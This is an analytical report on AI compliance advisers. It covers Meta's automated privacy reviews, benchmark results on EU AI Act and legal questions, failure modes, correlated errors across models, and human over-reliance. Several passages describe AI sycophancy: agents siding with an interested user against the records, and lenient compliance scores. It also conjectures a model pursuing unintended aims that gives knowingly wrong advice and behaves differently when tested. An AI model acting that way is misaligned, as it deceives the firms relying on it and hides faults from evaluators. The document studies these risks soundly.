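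Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is a prominent example of automated compliance, but accounts of what it automated conflict. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025) drew on internal documents to report that Meta would soon automate up to 90 per cent of its assessments of risks to privacy and society. Meta has had to review its products for privacy under a 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. Previously, risk assessors had to approve an update before a product team could release it to billions of users. Under the new process, the team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an "instant decision" listing the risks and what to do about them. The team would then verify for itself that it had met the requirements. Projects would get human review only in some cases, such as when they involved new risks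 or the team asked for it.

Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing those that no human had assessed, but internal documents showed that it was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Zvika Krieger, a former director at Meta, objected that most engineers are not privacy experts and that the company judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch.

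Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed the report in an interview with the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. He confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, but said the system applies rules people wrote in advance, for instance on deleting data, and sends anything the rules don't cover to a person. If his account is right, fixed-rule software could account for part of the 90 per cent, with people still deciding what the law requires.

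Meta has since moved further towards automation. In October 2025 it laid off members of a compliance team, citing a shift to AI, according to Bloomberg Government. The team belonged to an organisation that had rebuilt Meta's privacy programme from 2019, partly to comply with a $5 billion settlement with the FTC. Meta declined to say how many people it had laid off or how many remained.

Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (March 2026) that AI usually does a "first pass" while experts check for accuracy, and that manual processes should be "the fallback — not the default". He doesn't give the share of reviews that Meta has automated, so his account doesn't confirm the 90 per cent, and he gives no error rate. It is also unclear whether experts check every review or only a sample, in which case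 the AI's recommendation would decide the rest.

Two later reports about Meta are easy to confuse with this one, but neither shows that the company reversed its automation of risk reviews. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) is about judging users' posts, not Meta's own products. *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* (Shanklin, 2026), published in August 2026, reports that Meta dropped a plan for wider layoffs. Capital.ro's *Planul lui Mark Zuckerberg de a înlocui angajații Meta cu AI*, which summarises the Reuters investigation behind that story, adds that AI agents had not raised productivity as much as Meta hoped.

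Meta's reasons support several explanations. Protti mentions hundreds of changing data protection laws, but also tens of thousands of reviews a year. Sherman wanted to speed up processes and pointed out that Meta is a technology company, while NPR cites competition from TikTok and others. NPR also reports that decisions about products and user data in the EU were to stay with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland, which might partly shield users there from the change. This is slight evidence against complexity as the main cause, because the EU would be an obvious place to start if complex rules were driving the automation. Still, Meta may have had separate legal reasons for keeping those decisions in Ireland.

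### How to identify the effect

A better test would compare firms just above and just below a regulatory threshold. Suppose a law imposes extra duties on firms with 50 or more employees. Firms with 48 and 52 employees should otherwise be much alike, so if the average share of compliance decisions they delegate to AI jumps at 50, the law is probably the cause. The size of the jump would measure the law's effect.

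To measure D, researchers would sample decisions from each firm's records and interview the people who made them. They would count a decision as delegated if the AI's recommendation settled it and nobody checked the recommendation against an independent source. D is the share of decisions delegated rather than the total, because a firm with more duties will make more decisions of every kind.

Some firms would stay at 49 employees to avoid the law, and these might be unusually worried about compliance. Researchers could reduce this problem by grouping firms by the size they were before lawmakers announced the threshold. They should also measure delegation before the announcement, when it should not jump at 50 employees. If it does, something else distinguishes the two groups, such as an older law with the same threshold.

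Organisations may not change suddenly when a law takes effect. TechCentral.ie's *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* reports that when the EU postponed its rules on high-risk AI by 16 months, 49 per cent of 114 senior compliance professionals in Ireland said their organisations carried on with their AI governance work regardless, and only 4 per cent had slowed or paused it. A study that started on the legal deadline could miss much of the response.

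The hardest problem in isolating the effect of complexity is that crossing a regulatory size threshold usually brings more duties, higher costs and greater complexity together. Researchers could compare two thresholds with similar penalties and costs, one that adds a few plain duties and one that adds duties full of cross-references and exceptions. A larger jump in reliance on AI advisers at the second threshold would support the claim that complexity causes it. The result would apply to firms near that size, not to much larger ones such as Meta.

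Existing data are unlikely to show whether complexity leads organisations to rely on AI advisers. In its *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2026), the EBA asked 85 banks which AI techniques they used for each purpose, and whether regulatory and compliance automation was among their three largest areas of digital spending. But 85 banks are too few to compare those just above and below a threshold, and spending on automation doesn't show who makes the decisions.

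Researchers could better isolate the effect of complexity with an experiment that gives compliance staff the same duties in either a simple or a complicated draft, offers everyone the same AI adviser, and records who checks its answers. Colliard and Georg's artificial banking rules would be a good starting point, although participants may delegate more freely than they would at work because they risk no real penalty.

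## How often is the advice right, and how does it fail?

In a 2026 test, the best AI compliance advisers gave fully correct answers to about nine in ten questions on a single law. Other tests suggest accuracy is lower when the law has recently changed or when the adviser has to ask the user for the facts.

### The EU AI Act challenge

*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) reports the results of a challenge for which the team prepared 110 questions on the EU's AI Act. An easy one asked how the Act defines "risk". A hard one asked which provisions a private contractor should read if it runs a region's gas supply, licenses an AI system, adapts it to local data and puts it into service under its own brand. Each question had up to five criteria, and an answer was strictly correct only if it met all of them.

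The organisers contacted about 50 companies, university labs and individuals. Five entered a specialist assistant, and none of the five had seen the questions. The organisers compared the assistants with three general-purpose baselines: GPT-5.5 with web search, GPT-5.5 with five retrieved excerpts, and an unnamed model from early 2025 with built-in search.

In the single-turn mode, each system just answered the question. In the harder mode, it answered the question after a scripted conversation. A simulated user then objected that the answer might contain hallucinations, and only the system's second answer counted.

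| System | Type | Strictly correct, single turn | Strictly correct, after the objection | Professional tone, single turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansvar AI | Specialist | 90.3% | 87.0% | 99.7% |
| GPT-5.5 with retrieval | Baseline | 89.4% | 89.1% | 100% |
| Pharos Labs | Specialist | 89.1% | 86.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 with web search | Baseline | 89.1% | 84.8% | 100% |
| Antifragile AI | Specialist | 81.2% | 80.0% | 99.1% |
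| Anonymous company | Specialist | 80.6% | 85.2% | 98.5% |
| Model with built-in search | Baseline | 70.9% | 76.7% | 99.1% |
| Anonymous university lab | Specialist | 62.7% | 61.8% | 97.3% |

Only Pharos Labs and Ansvar AI beat all three baselines on the overall score, which combined eight measures, including brevity, citations and speed. They had no real lead on strict correctness. Pharos Labs got 98 of the 110 single-turn questions right, Ansvar AI 99 or 100 (the grading varied slightly between runs), and GPT-5.5 with basic retrieval 98 or 99. After the objection, GPT-5.5 with retrieval came first.

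The two specialists did better overall mainly because they wrote shorter answers and cited provisions more precisely, which helps anyone who has to check the citations. But each got at most one or two more questions right than GPT-5.5.

Tone did not help distinguish good advice from bad. The university lab's assistant got 41 of the 110 single-turn questions at least partly wrong, but 97.3 per cent of its answers were judged professional and clear.

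There are reasons to be careful with these figures. Regenold GmbH, the German company that ran the challenge, paid for all of it, and all three authors are affiliated with the company. They conclude that firms should evaluate assistants thoroughly before adopting them, which is in the interest of a company that runs evaluations. Entry was also voluntary, so developers who expected a poor result may have stayed away.

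An OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, graded the answers, and it may have favoured the two baselines that used another OpenAI model. A human reviewer checked 50 of its judgments and agreed with all of them. This is good evidence that GPT-5.4 applied the criteria as written, but it doesn't show that the criteria were right or complete. An answer that met every criterion but also invented a regulatory duty would still have counted as correct.

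Some criteria may have been too strict. Annex III of the Act lists uses of AI, such as hiring, that normally count as high-risk. One question was whether a system that structures information or removes duplicates for such a use is high-risk. The criterion required a clear "no", so "not necessarily" counted as a failure. The systems failed this criterion in 45 of 48 judgments and failed a similar question in 43.

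Virgolin and colleagues concede that these failures may partly reflect the annotator's preference. But the criterion may be wrong as well as strict. According to the scripted conversation in their own harder mode, the exception for narrow procedural tasks does not apply when a system profiles people. If a tool that removes duplicate applications also profiles the applicants, "not necessarily" is the better answer, and Pharos Labs gave it to both questions. Marking both as correct would raise its score to 100 out of 110, or 90.9 per cent, so the dispute has little effect on the overall result.

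Questions that the annotator considered hard had a strict failure rate of 31 per cent, against 17 per cent for easy ones. This may be because hard questions had about twice as many criteria, which gave the systems more chances to leave something out. After adjustment for the number of criteria, there was no significant link between difficulty and failure.

### Advice to keep unnecessary logs

One question was whether a company that had deployed a high-risk AI system could use it for something outside its intended use, and whether it needed to keep logs for the new use. The company's legal team was certain that the new use did not fall into any high-risk category.

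The Act's duty to keep logs applies only to high-risk systems, and in the question the new use is not high-risk. Pharos Labs' assistant was therefore wrong to answer that logs "must still be retained for at least six months", though that would be right for the original use if the company continued it.

The systems failed this criterion in 39 of 48 judgments. Each of the eight systems received six judgments, so at least seven failed at least once.

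Checking the citation might not have exposed the mistake, because the provision on logs does contain the six-month period the assistant gave. To catch the error, a reader would have to notice that the duty depends on a condition that the new use does not meet.

Following this advice would not breach the AI Act, but it would waste some storage, and if the logs contained personal data, keeping them without a legal reason could create a privacy problem. Another error was more dangerous. Asked what a provider must do on learning that its high-risk system presents a risk, Pharos Labs' assistant answered that immediate corrective action was necessary only if the system was considered non-compliant. The expected answer was to investigate the causes and take corrective action immediately. A firm that followed the assistant's advice could leave a dangerous system running. Both errors count equally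 under strict correctness, so a firm can't tell from the score how much harm an assistant's mistakes would do.

### What 89 per cent means over 20 questions

A firm rarely has only one question. Suppose the office manager in Denver asks an adviser 20 questions, and each answer has an 89 per cent chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 answers are right is

0.89²⁰ ≈ 0.097,

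or about 10 per cent. On average, 2.2 of the answers would be wrong, and she would not know which. To have a 90 per cent chance of 20 correct answers, she would need an adviser that was right 99.5 per cent of the time.

Errors may not be independent. If all 20 answers depended on the same definition, the adviser might get all of them right or all of them wrong. In that extreme case, the chance of a perfect set would be 89 per cent, but the average number of errors would still be 2.2, because all 20 answers would be wrong in the other 11 per cent of cases.

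The challenge did not include lawyers, so its 89 per cent accuracy can't be compared with that of professional advice. But advice that accurate could easily be an improvement for the many small firms that would otherwise guess.

### AIReg-Bench

Compliance also involves judging whether a firm's own documents show that it has met its duties. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on this task. The team includes Marino and Lane, who designed the agent that inspects and repairs AI systems. The paper cites estimates that assessing one AI system can take up to two and a half days and cost €7,500, so a model that did the work reliably could save a lot of time and money.

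The researchers used a language model to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk AI systems, including systems for hiring and credit scoring. Each excerpt concerned a single article of the AI Act. Three people from a group of six with legal training (law students, graduates and qualified lawyers) scored each excerpt from 1 (very low probability of compliance) to 5 (very high). Ten models then scored the same excerpts, and the researchers compared each model's score with the median of the three human scores.

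Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed most closely with the human scores, with a weighted kappa of 0.863. Weighted kappa measures agreement and counts large disagreements more than small ones, with 1 being perfect agreement and 0 what chance would produce. The model's score was within one point of the human median for 113 of the 120 excerpts, but one point on a five-point scale can be the difference between "probably compliant" and "unclear".

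The experts often disagreed with each other. Their agreement was 0.651 on a similar scale, and they gave one excerpt about credit scoring scores of 1, 5 and 5. Marino and colleagues attribute this partly to the newness of the Act, which courts had not yet interpreted. A model that matches the experts' median score therefore gives an answer similar to a review panel's, but a regulator or a court might still reject that answer.

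Some models were too lenient. OpenAI's o3 mini gave a higher score than the human median for 54.2 per cent of the excerpts and a lower one for only 1.7 per cent, even though the researchers had worded the instructions to discourage flattery. When they asked GPT-4o to be "harsh" and "critical", it became less lenient, but its other results got worse. Leniency matters a lot here because a firm that wrongly believes it complies has no reason to look further.

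These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. But the test was easier than real work in some ways. Each model received the relevant article and document, so it didn't have to find the law or ask about missing facts.

A model can also reach the right verdict without using the rule. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) gave five models a case and a rule and asked whether the case complied. They then deleted the rule, replaced it with one from a different field, or reversed its obligations by changing "must" to "must not". The verdict changed in only 5.3 per cent of cases after deletion, 8.2 per cent after replacement and 7.0 per cent after reversal.

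The four general-purpose models were still right 90 to 92 per cent of the time with the original rule, and deleting that rule changed their accuracy by less than 4 percentage points. Sadhu and colleagues, who work for the AI company Lexsi Labs, attribute much of this to easy cases, in which the facts alone suggest the answer. A person can also recognise fraud without reading the statute. But high accuracy on familiar cases is weak evidence that a model would apply an unfamiliar rule, such as one passed last month. These were also fairly small open models, so the result may not hold for the strongest systems.

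### Does specialist training help?

Tests on tax and legal questions conflict on whether specialist models do better than general ones. *SteuerLLM* (2026) used questions from German university tax law exams and found that specialist training and design mattered more than a model's size. On *TaxPraBen* (2026), a test of Chinese tax practice, the top three of 19 models were general ones (ERNIE-3.5, Grok 3 and ChatGPT), although Chinese models had an advantage on local terms and policies.

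*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models in simulated consultations on Chinese and American cases. LegalOne-8B, a specialist legal model, came last. It was also much smaller than the leading models, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of specialist training. Still, a buyer can't infer much about a model's accuracy from the label "specialist".

### How advice fails

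The table lists eight ways advice can fail, with an example of each from the invented furniture maker. "Measured" means that at least one of the tests in this section recorded the failure, not that anyone knows how often it happens in real firms.

| Failure | In the invented firm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated law | The adviser applies the small-firm exemption from Colorado's repealed act | Measured |
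| Missed cross-reference | The adviser finds the definition of "consumer" but misses the duty to send notices | Measured |
| Omitted fact | The office manager doesn't mention the employee in Chicago, and the adviser doesn't ask | Measured |
| False premise accepted | She writes that the law can't apply because a person makes every hire, and the adviser builds on that | Measured |
| Agreement with the user | She says she hopes to avoid new paperwork, and the adviser tells her that she can | Measured in related tasks |
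| Input written to obtain a favourable verdict | The firm calls its rankings "advisory" because it expects the word to help | Conjecture |
| Vendor's interests | An adviser built into the hiring software plays down duties that might put customers off | Conjecture |
| Model's own aims | The model gives advice that serves an aim its developer did not intend | Conjecture |

**Outdated law.** *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested models on German statutes, including two on tax. In one question, a tenant objects by email in February 2025 to the termination of a lease. Before 1 January 2025 the objection had to be in writing and signed, but since then an email has been enough.

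Answering from memory, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome on 40 per cent of 115 questions about amendments made after the models' training data ended, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so on 24 per cent. Many questions had only two possible outcomes, so guessing could have done about as well or better. Neither model gave any answer with fully correct reasoning. Claude declined to answer 22 questions, while ChatGPT declined none.

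Web search raised the two models' scores to only 47 and 63 per cent, while retrieval restricted to the provisions in force on the relevant date raised them to between 83 and 87 per cent. Accuracy fell substantially when Prior and colleagues removed the date restriction for some of the questions.

Firms sometimes need to know old law too, for instance when a regulator asks about something they did three years ago. On 113 questions governed by an earlier version of a statute, ChatGPT-5.2 answered 50 per cent correctly from memory, 47 per cent with web search and 73 per cent with the date restriction. Web search tended to do better on recent law than on older law, so searching the web first is a poor way to answer questions about older law.

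A vendor can't always rely on a model to keep its library of laws up to date. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reports an experiment in which models merged amendments into the text of statutes. The merged text was exactly right in 50 per cent of cases with a single amendment and 21 per cent with a chain of amendments, though some of the inexact versions may have differed only in harmless wording.

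A test of compliance advice can also go out of date. The AI Act challenge ran until mid-August 2026 but scored answers against the law as of 1 May, before the EU's AI omnibus postponed the high-risk duties. An assistant that correctly gave the new dates could have lost marks.

**Missed cross-references.** Some of the German questions depended on several provisions. With the date restriction and a table of contents to choose provisions from, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right outcome on 79 per cent of these questions, compared with 81 per cent of single-provision ones. But it identified the legal basis perfectly on only 35 per cent of them, compared with 59 per cent of single-provision ones. It often reached the right outcome while omitting or misidentifying some of the relevant law.

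The AI Act challenge had a similar result. One question asked about duties for AI systems that interact directly with people, and the expected references were two paragraphs of Article 50. All eight systems missed at least one expected reference in both modes. A firm that read only the paragraphs its adviser cited could miss a duty in one that was left out.

An AI system may give advice without asking for important facts that the user has left out. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites an experiment in which language models filled in missing information without saying so 41.1 per cent of the time. Telling a model to ask helps only partly. *LexPilot* (2026), a test based on Chinese civil cases, explicitly instructed models to ask for missing details, but the best model, Claude Opus 5, still failed to ask a relevant and answerable question within two rounds in 25.83 per cent of consultations.

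*DLawBench* tested models on whole consultations. Lawyers and other legal experts turned 461 court cases into stories told from a client's point of view. Each model questioned a simulated client for up to ten turns and then wrote a legal memo. GPT-5.5, the best of the 26 models, covered 84 per cent of the facts but asked only 58 per cent of the follow-up questions that the experts considered necessary. Its score for legal reasoning was 0.562 out of 1. This is an average over many facts and legal issues, not the share of memos that were right.

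Models did worse with clients who deferred to them or were reluctant to talk than with clients who challenged them. Zhang and colleagues call this a paradox, because deferential clients need guidance most. An office manager who doesn't know which facts matter may well defer to the model.

An AI system can give wrong advice by accepting a client's false premise. In one *DLawBench* case, a client believed that an employer owed unpaid performance pay as wages. Claude Opus 4.6 covered 95 per cent of the facts, but it adopted the client's theory without testing whether a contract or company policy entitled the client to the bonus, and it scored zero on the legal issues. Checking the memo against the conversation would not have revealed the error, because every claim in the memo had support there.

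In 2024 Dahl and colleagues documented that the models of the time made up law and failed to correct users' mistaken assumptions. Those error rates are weak evidence about current systems, but in the *DLawBench* case a much stronger model also failed to correct a user's mistaken assumption.

An AI system can give wrong advice because it agrees with what the user wants, a failure researchers call sycophancy. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) attributes it partly to training on human preferences, which reward agreement with the user. In an experiment the paper describes, an AI agent assessed sales leads. When a sales representative with an interest in the outcome contradicted the company's records, the agent followed the representative in nearly every case.

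The AI Act challenge is more reassuring. After the simulated user objected, six of the eight systems lost between 0.3 and 4.3 percentage points of strict correctness, and the other two gained about 5 points each. Virgolin and colleagues suggest that the objection prompted weaker systems to improve a poor first answer. But the simulated user only expressed doubt. The challenge didn't test how systems respond to a user who presses for a particular answer, such as an office manager who writes "we're exempt, aren't we?"

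**Inputs written to obtain a favourable verdict.** Marino and colleagues warn that developers could manipulate their technical documentation to get a good assessment from a model, but they didn't measure how well this works. The sales representative experiment makes it plausible, as does the finding that verdicts often depend more on the description of the case than on the rule. A firm could do this without lying, by trying several truthful descriptions of the same hiring process and keeping the one the adviser approves.

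A vendor chooses which sources its adviser searches, what instructions the model receives and how strong the warnings are. A vendor that also sells audits could profit if the adviser recommends too many of them, and one that sells hiring software could profit if the adviser finds few duties. The accuracy tests in this section did not check whether advice favored the vendor's financial interests.

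**A model's own aims.** Training could leave a model with aims that its developer did not intend, and such a model might give advice that it had the information to recognise as wrong. Accuracy tests are badly suited to detecting this because they score a deliberate deception the same as an honest mistake. A model might also behave well in a test and differently in use. Such deception remains a conjecture for compliance advice, and firms have better-documented reasons to worry about outdated law and missing facts.

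### Shared errors

Shared errors are mistakes that different AI systems make on the same questions, so comparing their answers does not reveal them. For example, at least seven of the eight systems got the question about logs wrong at least once.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this on a much larger scale, comparing 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent by chance.

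When models made mistakes, models from the same company were more likely to make the same ones. So were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

AI models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about events with known outcomes, and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests overlapping training data, similar methods of training on human feedback and similar designs as possible causes. Some of the models may have seen some of the answers in training, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

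Copies of a single model are barely independent at all. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of agents running the same model. The number of independent forecasters that N correlated ones are worth is roughly

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation. For ten agents, this gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4. Nine extra copies therefore added less information than half an independent forecaster would have.

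Suppose that 1,000 firms ask the same compliance question, and each has an 11 per cent chance of getting a wrong answer. If the errors are independent, about 110 firms will be wrong, and almost always between 80 and 140. If all the firms use one model that always gives the same answer, there is an 89 per cent chance that none will be wrong and an 11 per cent chance that all 1,000 will be. The average is 110 in both cases, but the shared model could put the whole industry in breach at once.

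Real firms would fall somewhere in between, because they phrase questions differently and use different products. But *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that counting providers can overstate how different their models are. Vendors may also build on the same model without saying so. The organisers of the AI Act challenge did not ask entrants which models they used, and a firm that buys two AI advisers may not know which models they use.

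Nobody in these experiments broke a law, so a simultaneous breach by many firms is a prediction from the measured correlations. Human advice can also cause such a breach, for example when many firms copy the same law firm's template. A shared model can spread an error more widely, because it can give the same wrong answer to firms that have never heard of each other. The breach would also be harder to notice, because a firm that compared its practice with its competitors' would find that they all did the same thing.

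One advantage of a shared error is that, once somebody finds it, the developer may be able to correct it for every customer at once, while 110 unrelated errors would each need a separate correction. Firms that had already acted on the advice would still have to undo what they had done.

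## Why do people follow advice they have not checked?

Suppose an AI compliance adviser tells the office manager in Denver that only Colorado law applies to her firm, and she acts on it. She may not have considered that the answer could be wrong, or she may have had doubts but been too busy to look into them. She may also have searched Colorado's official website, found no mention of Illinois, and felt reassured. The firm ends up in breach in all three cases, but a warning that AI makes mistakes would help most in the first.

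*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on people who use AI to get something done, and distinguishes scepticism, verification and reliance, which studies often conflate. Scepticism means recognising that an answer may be inaccurate or need checking. Verification means checking the answer, even if the check misses the error. Reliance means letting the answer affect the decision. People can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or reject it without checking it.

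All 18 studies in the review's table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. So when people in an experiment rely less on wrong answers, it is often unclear whether they became more suspicious, checked more often or checked better.

Automation bias can produce two kinds of error, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls commission and omission. The office manager makes an error of commission if she follows the false statement that only Colorado law applies. She makes an error of omission if the adviser never mentions other states and she doesn't think of them either. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review of research in aviation, medicine and the military, which attributed over-reliance on automation to how people divide their limited attention. On that account, even conscientious people will miss errors when other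 work needs their attention. But following advice unchecked isn't always a sign of bias, because checking can take more effort than it is worth.

### Warnings, explanations and sources

General warnings are easy to add but seem to do little. Blanchard and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes had no detectable effect on whether medical students took its diagnostic advice. In another experiment, discrediting AI as a source in advance made participants more sceptical of AI in general, but particular false claims still influenced them about as much. A third experiment, with 400 participants, found that a permanent disclaimer could reduce over-reliance. But it generally didn't make people better at telling good advice from bad, and people who distrust every answer equally will reject correct ones too.

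Telling people where a system tends to fail looks more promising. It improved error detection in three kinds of task, though few studies have tried it. With a notice that an adviser often misses other states' laws, the office manager would at least know where to look.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran the best experiment on explanations and sources, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from an invented model. The answers were right or wrong, and came with or without an explanation and with or without clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers by less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, which only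 three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did.

Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make answers easier to check, while an explanation may only make an answer feel complete. This is a concern for compliance because language models explain their answers by default. Their participants answered factual questions with one correct answer, and a mistake could not put their employer in breach. Compliance staff have more to lose and usually know more about the subject, so they may read explanations more critically. But many compliance questions cannot be settled by opening a single source.

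Sources can also make matters worse, as Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. In their study, 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer and its citations, judged whether each citation supported the answer, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent overall. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

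The harm was concentrated where a citation seemed to support a wrong answer:

| Situation | No citation seemed to support the AI's answer | At least one citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: physician adopted the AI's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: physician kept their own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

The second row is based on only 48 decisions, and the researchers didn't control which citations looked convincing. Convincing citations may have accompanied wrong answers mainly on harder questions, where the physicians were already less sure of themselves. Still, the result is consistent with the AI Act challenge, where a user who opened the provision cited in the advice about unnecessary logs could easily have become more confident in the wrong answer.

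The physicians are a fair comparison for a bank's compliance officers, who can often answer a question unaided. The experiment may understate the problem, because the physicians had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's and had to assess every citation. A busy compliance officer may do neither. *Trusting the Tool* lists committing to an answer beforehand as one of the methods that reduce over-reliance. The office manager is in a weaker position than the compliance officer because she has no answer of her own to defend.

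### Lay people with medical and legal questions

People can also do badly with an AI adviser because they fail to use its good advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in Britain descriptions of medical problems. The participants had to name possible conditions and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers assigned each participant one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or let them use whatever they would normally use at home.

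When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2 per cent. The control group, most of whom searched the internet or relied on what they knew, named relevant conditions more often than the people using the models and chose the right action about as often.

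Over-reliance can't explain most of this. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, but users often left it out of their final answers. Only 34 per cent of the conditions the models suggested were correct, so users had to pick out the right ones. They were barely better at this than the models, as 38.7 per cent of the conditions they chose were correct. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, users also began by giving the model incomplete information.

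The office manager makes the same mistake when she leaves out the employee in Chicago. The study's findings apply well to small firms where nobody specialises in compliance, but less well to professionals, who know which facts matter. Its models are also old, and newer ones may ask better questions, although the best model in *LexPilot* still often failed to ask for the information it needed.

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest experiment on legal advice. Lawyers and a version of ChatGPT answered the same 18 questions on British traffic, planning and property law. Lay people then rated how confident they would feel acting on the advice, from 1 to 9. A group of 50 people who didn't know who had written the advice gave the model's answers an average of 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. In a second experiment with 78 people, the averages were 7.08 and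 6.82. Another group of 50 knew the source and rated the two about equally.

The gap between the two ratings is small, and it matters more that both are high. One question mentioned a ticket under section 5(1)(a) of a "Road Traffic Offenses law". The model explained what that section prohibited. The lawyer inferred that the ticket probably referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which concerns something else. A lay reader would have little reason to prefer the lawyer's answer, and might well prefer the model's because it accepted the question as asked.

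Schneiders and colleagues measured what people said they would do. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined what people do with their own problems, using 153 descriptions on Reddit of turning to AI for legal advice. Most didn't mention checking the advice, though some of the writers may have checked without saying so. A minority compared answers from several models, which is a weak test because different models can make the same errors.

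None of these studies involved compliance staff using an adviser that their employer had provided. Blanchard and colleagues find that field studies of organisations' own advisers, of any kind, are rare, so the evidence doesn't show how often compliance staff skip checks. An employer's logo could make staff trust an adviser more, or the risk of dismissal could make them more careful.

### When is a check worth its cost?

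Checking an answer pays when

p × q × L > c,

where p is the probability that the answer is wrong, q is the chance that the check would catch the error, L is the loss from acting on it, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose an adviser is wrong 1 per cent of the time, a lawyer's review costs €3,000 and catches half of the errors, and a breach costs €200,000. The review saves an expected 0.01 × 0.5 × €200,000 = €1,000, so the firm should skip it.

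If the firm asks 500 such questions, it should still expect five errors. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 500 answers are right is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. A manager could therefore make a sensible decision each time and still be almost certain to approve at least one breach.

Skipping the reviews can still be rational despite those five errors. Without reviews, the firm's expected loss is €1 million. Reviewing every answer would cost €1.5 million and still leave €500,000 in expected losses, for a total of €2 million. But this result depends heavily on the numbers, all of which are invented except the 11 per cent error rate, which is roughly that of the best systems in the AI Act challenge.

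| Change to the example | p | q | L | c | Expected saving | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 50% | €200,000 | €3,000 | €1,000 | No |
| Higher error rate | 11% | 50% | €200,000 | €3,000 | €11,000 | Yes |
| Higher error rate, but milder errors | 11% | 50% | €20,000 | €3,000 | €1,100 | No |
| Employee reads the cited provision instead | 1% | 10% | €200,000 | €15 | €200 | Yes |
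| Each error also costs other people €500,000 | 1% | 50% | €700,000 | €3,000 | €3,500 | Yes, for society |

A quick, unreliable check can therefore be worth doing when a thorough one isn't. The last row matters for regulation because a firm that counts only its own losses will check too little. For example, if the furniture maker's mistake deprives rejected applicants of an explanation or a human review, some of the harm falls on them.

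The formula leaves out some things that favour checking. A €200,000 loss could bankrupt a small firm, so the firm might reasonably pay more for a check than it expects the check to save, much as people buy insurance. A check can also reveal a mistake that affects many earlier answers. The formula also ignores the risk that a reviewer overrules correct advice, which counts against checking.

It also treats the firm as one person. In practice, the office manager gives up her afternoon to do the check, while the firm would pay the penalty, perhaps years later, so she may skip checks that are worthwhile for the firm.

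Nobody in the office knows the error rate or the catch rate either, and it takes a long time to learn them from experience. With a 1 per cent error rate and a 50 per cent catch rate, a reviewer finds one error per 200 checks on average. After 50 checks, there is a 78 per cent chance that she has found nothing, and she could easily conclude that she is wasting her time. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) offers some support for the idea that finding errors affects how much people check. In its survey of 380 Indian law students, those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often. But the students described their own habits, and those who check more are also more likely to discover fabrications.

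### Does checking use up the time saved?

In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) argues that the more efficient AI makes legal work, the more lawyers need to verify the AI's output, so the net benefit is often negligible. He reasons that AI models have no dependable link to the facts, while lawyers must stand by the accuracy of everything they produce. He calls this argument a hypothesis in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). His argument is about lawyers, but a compliance department that must answer to a regulator is in a similar position.

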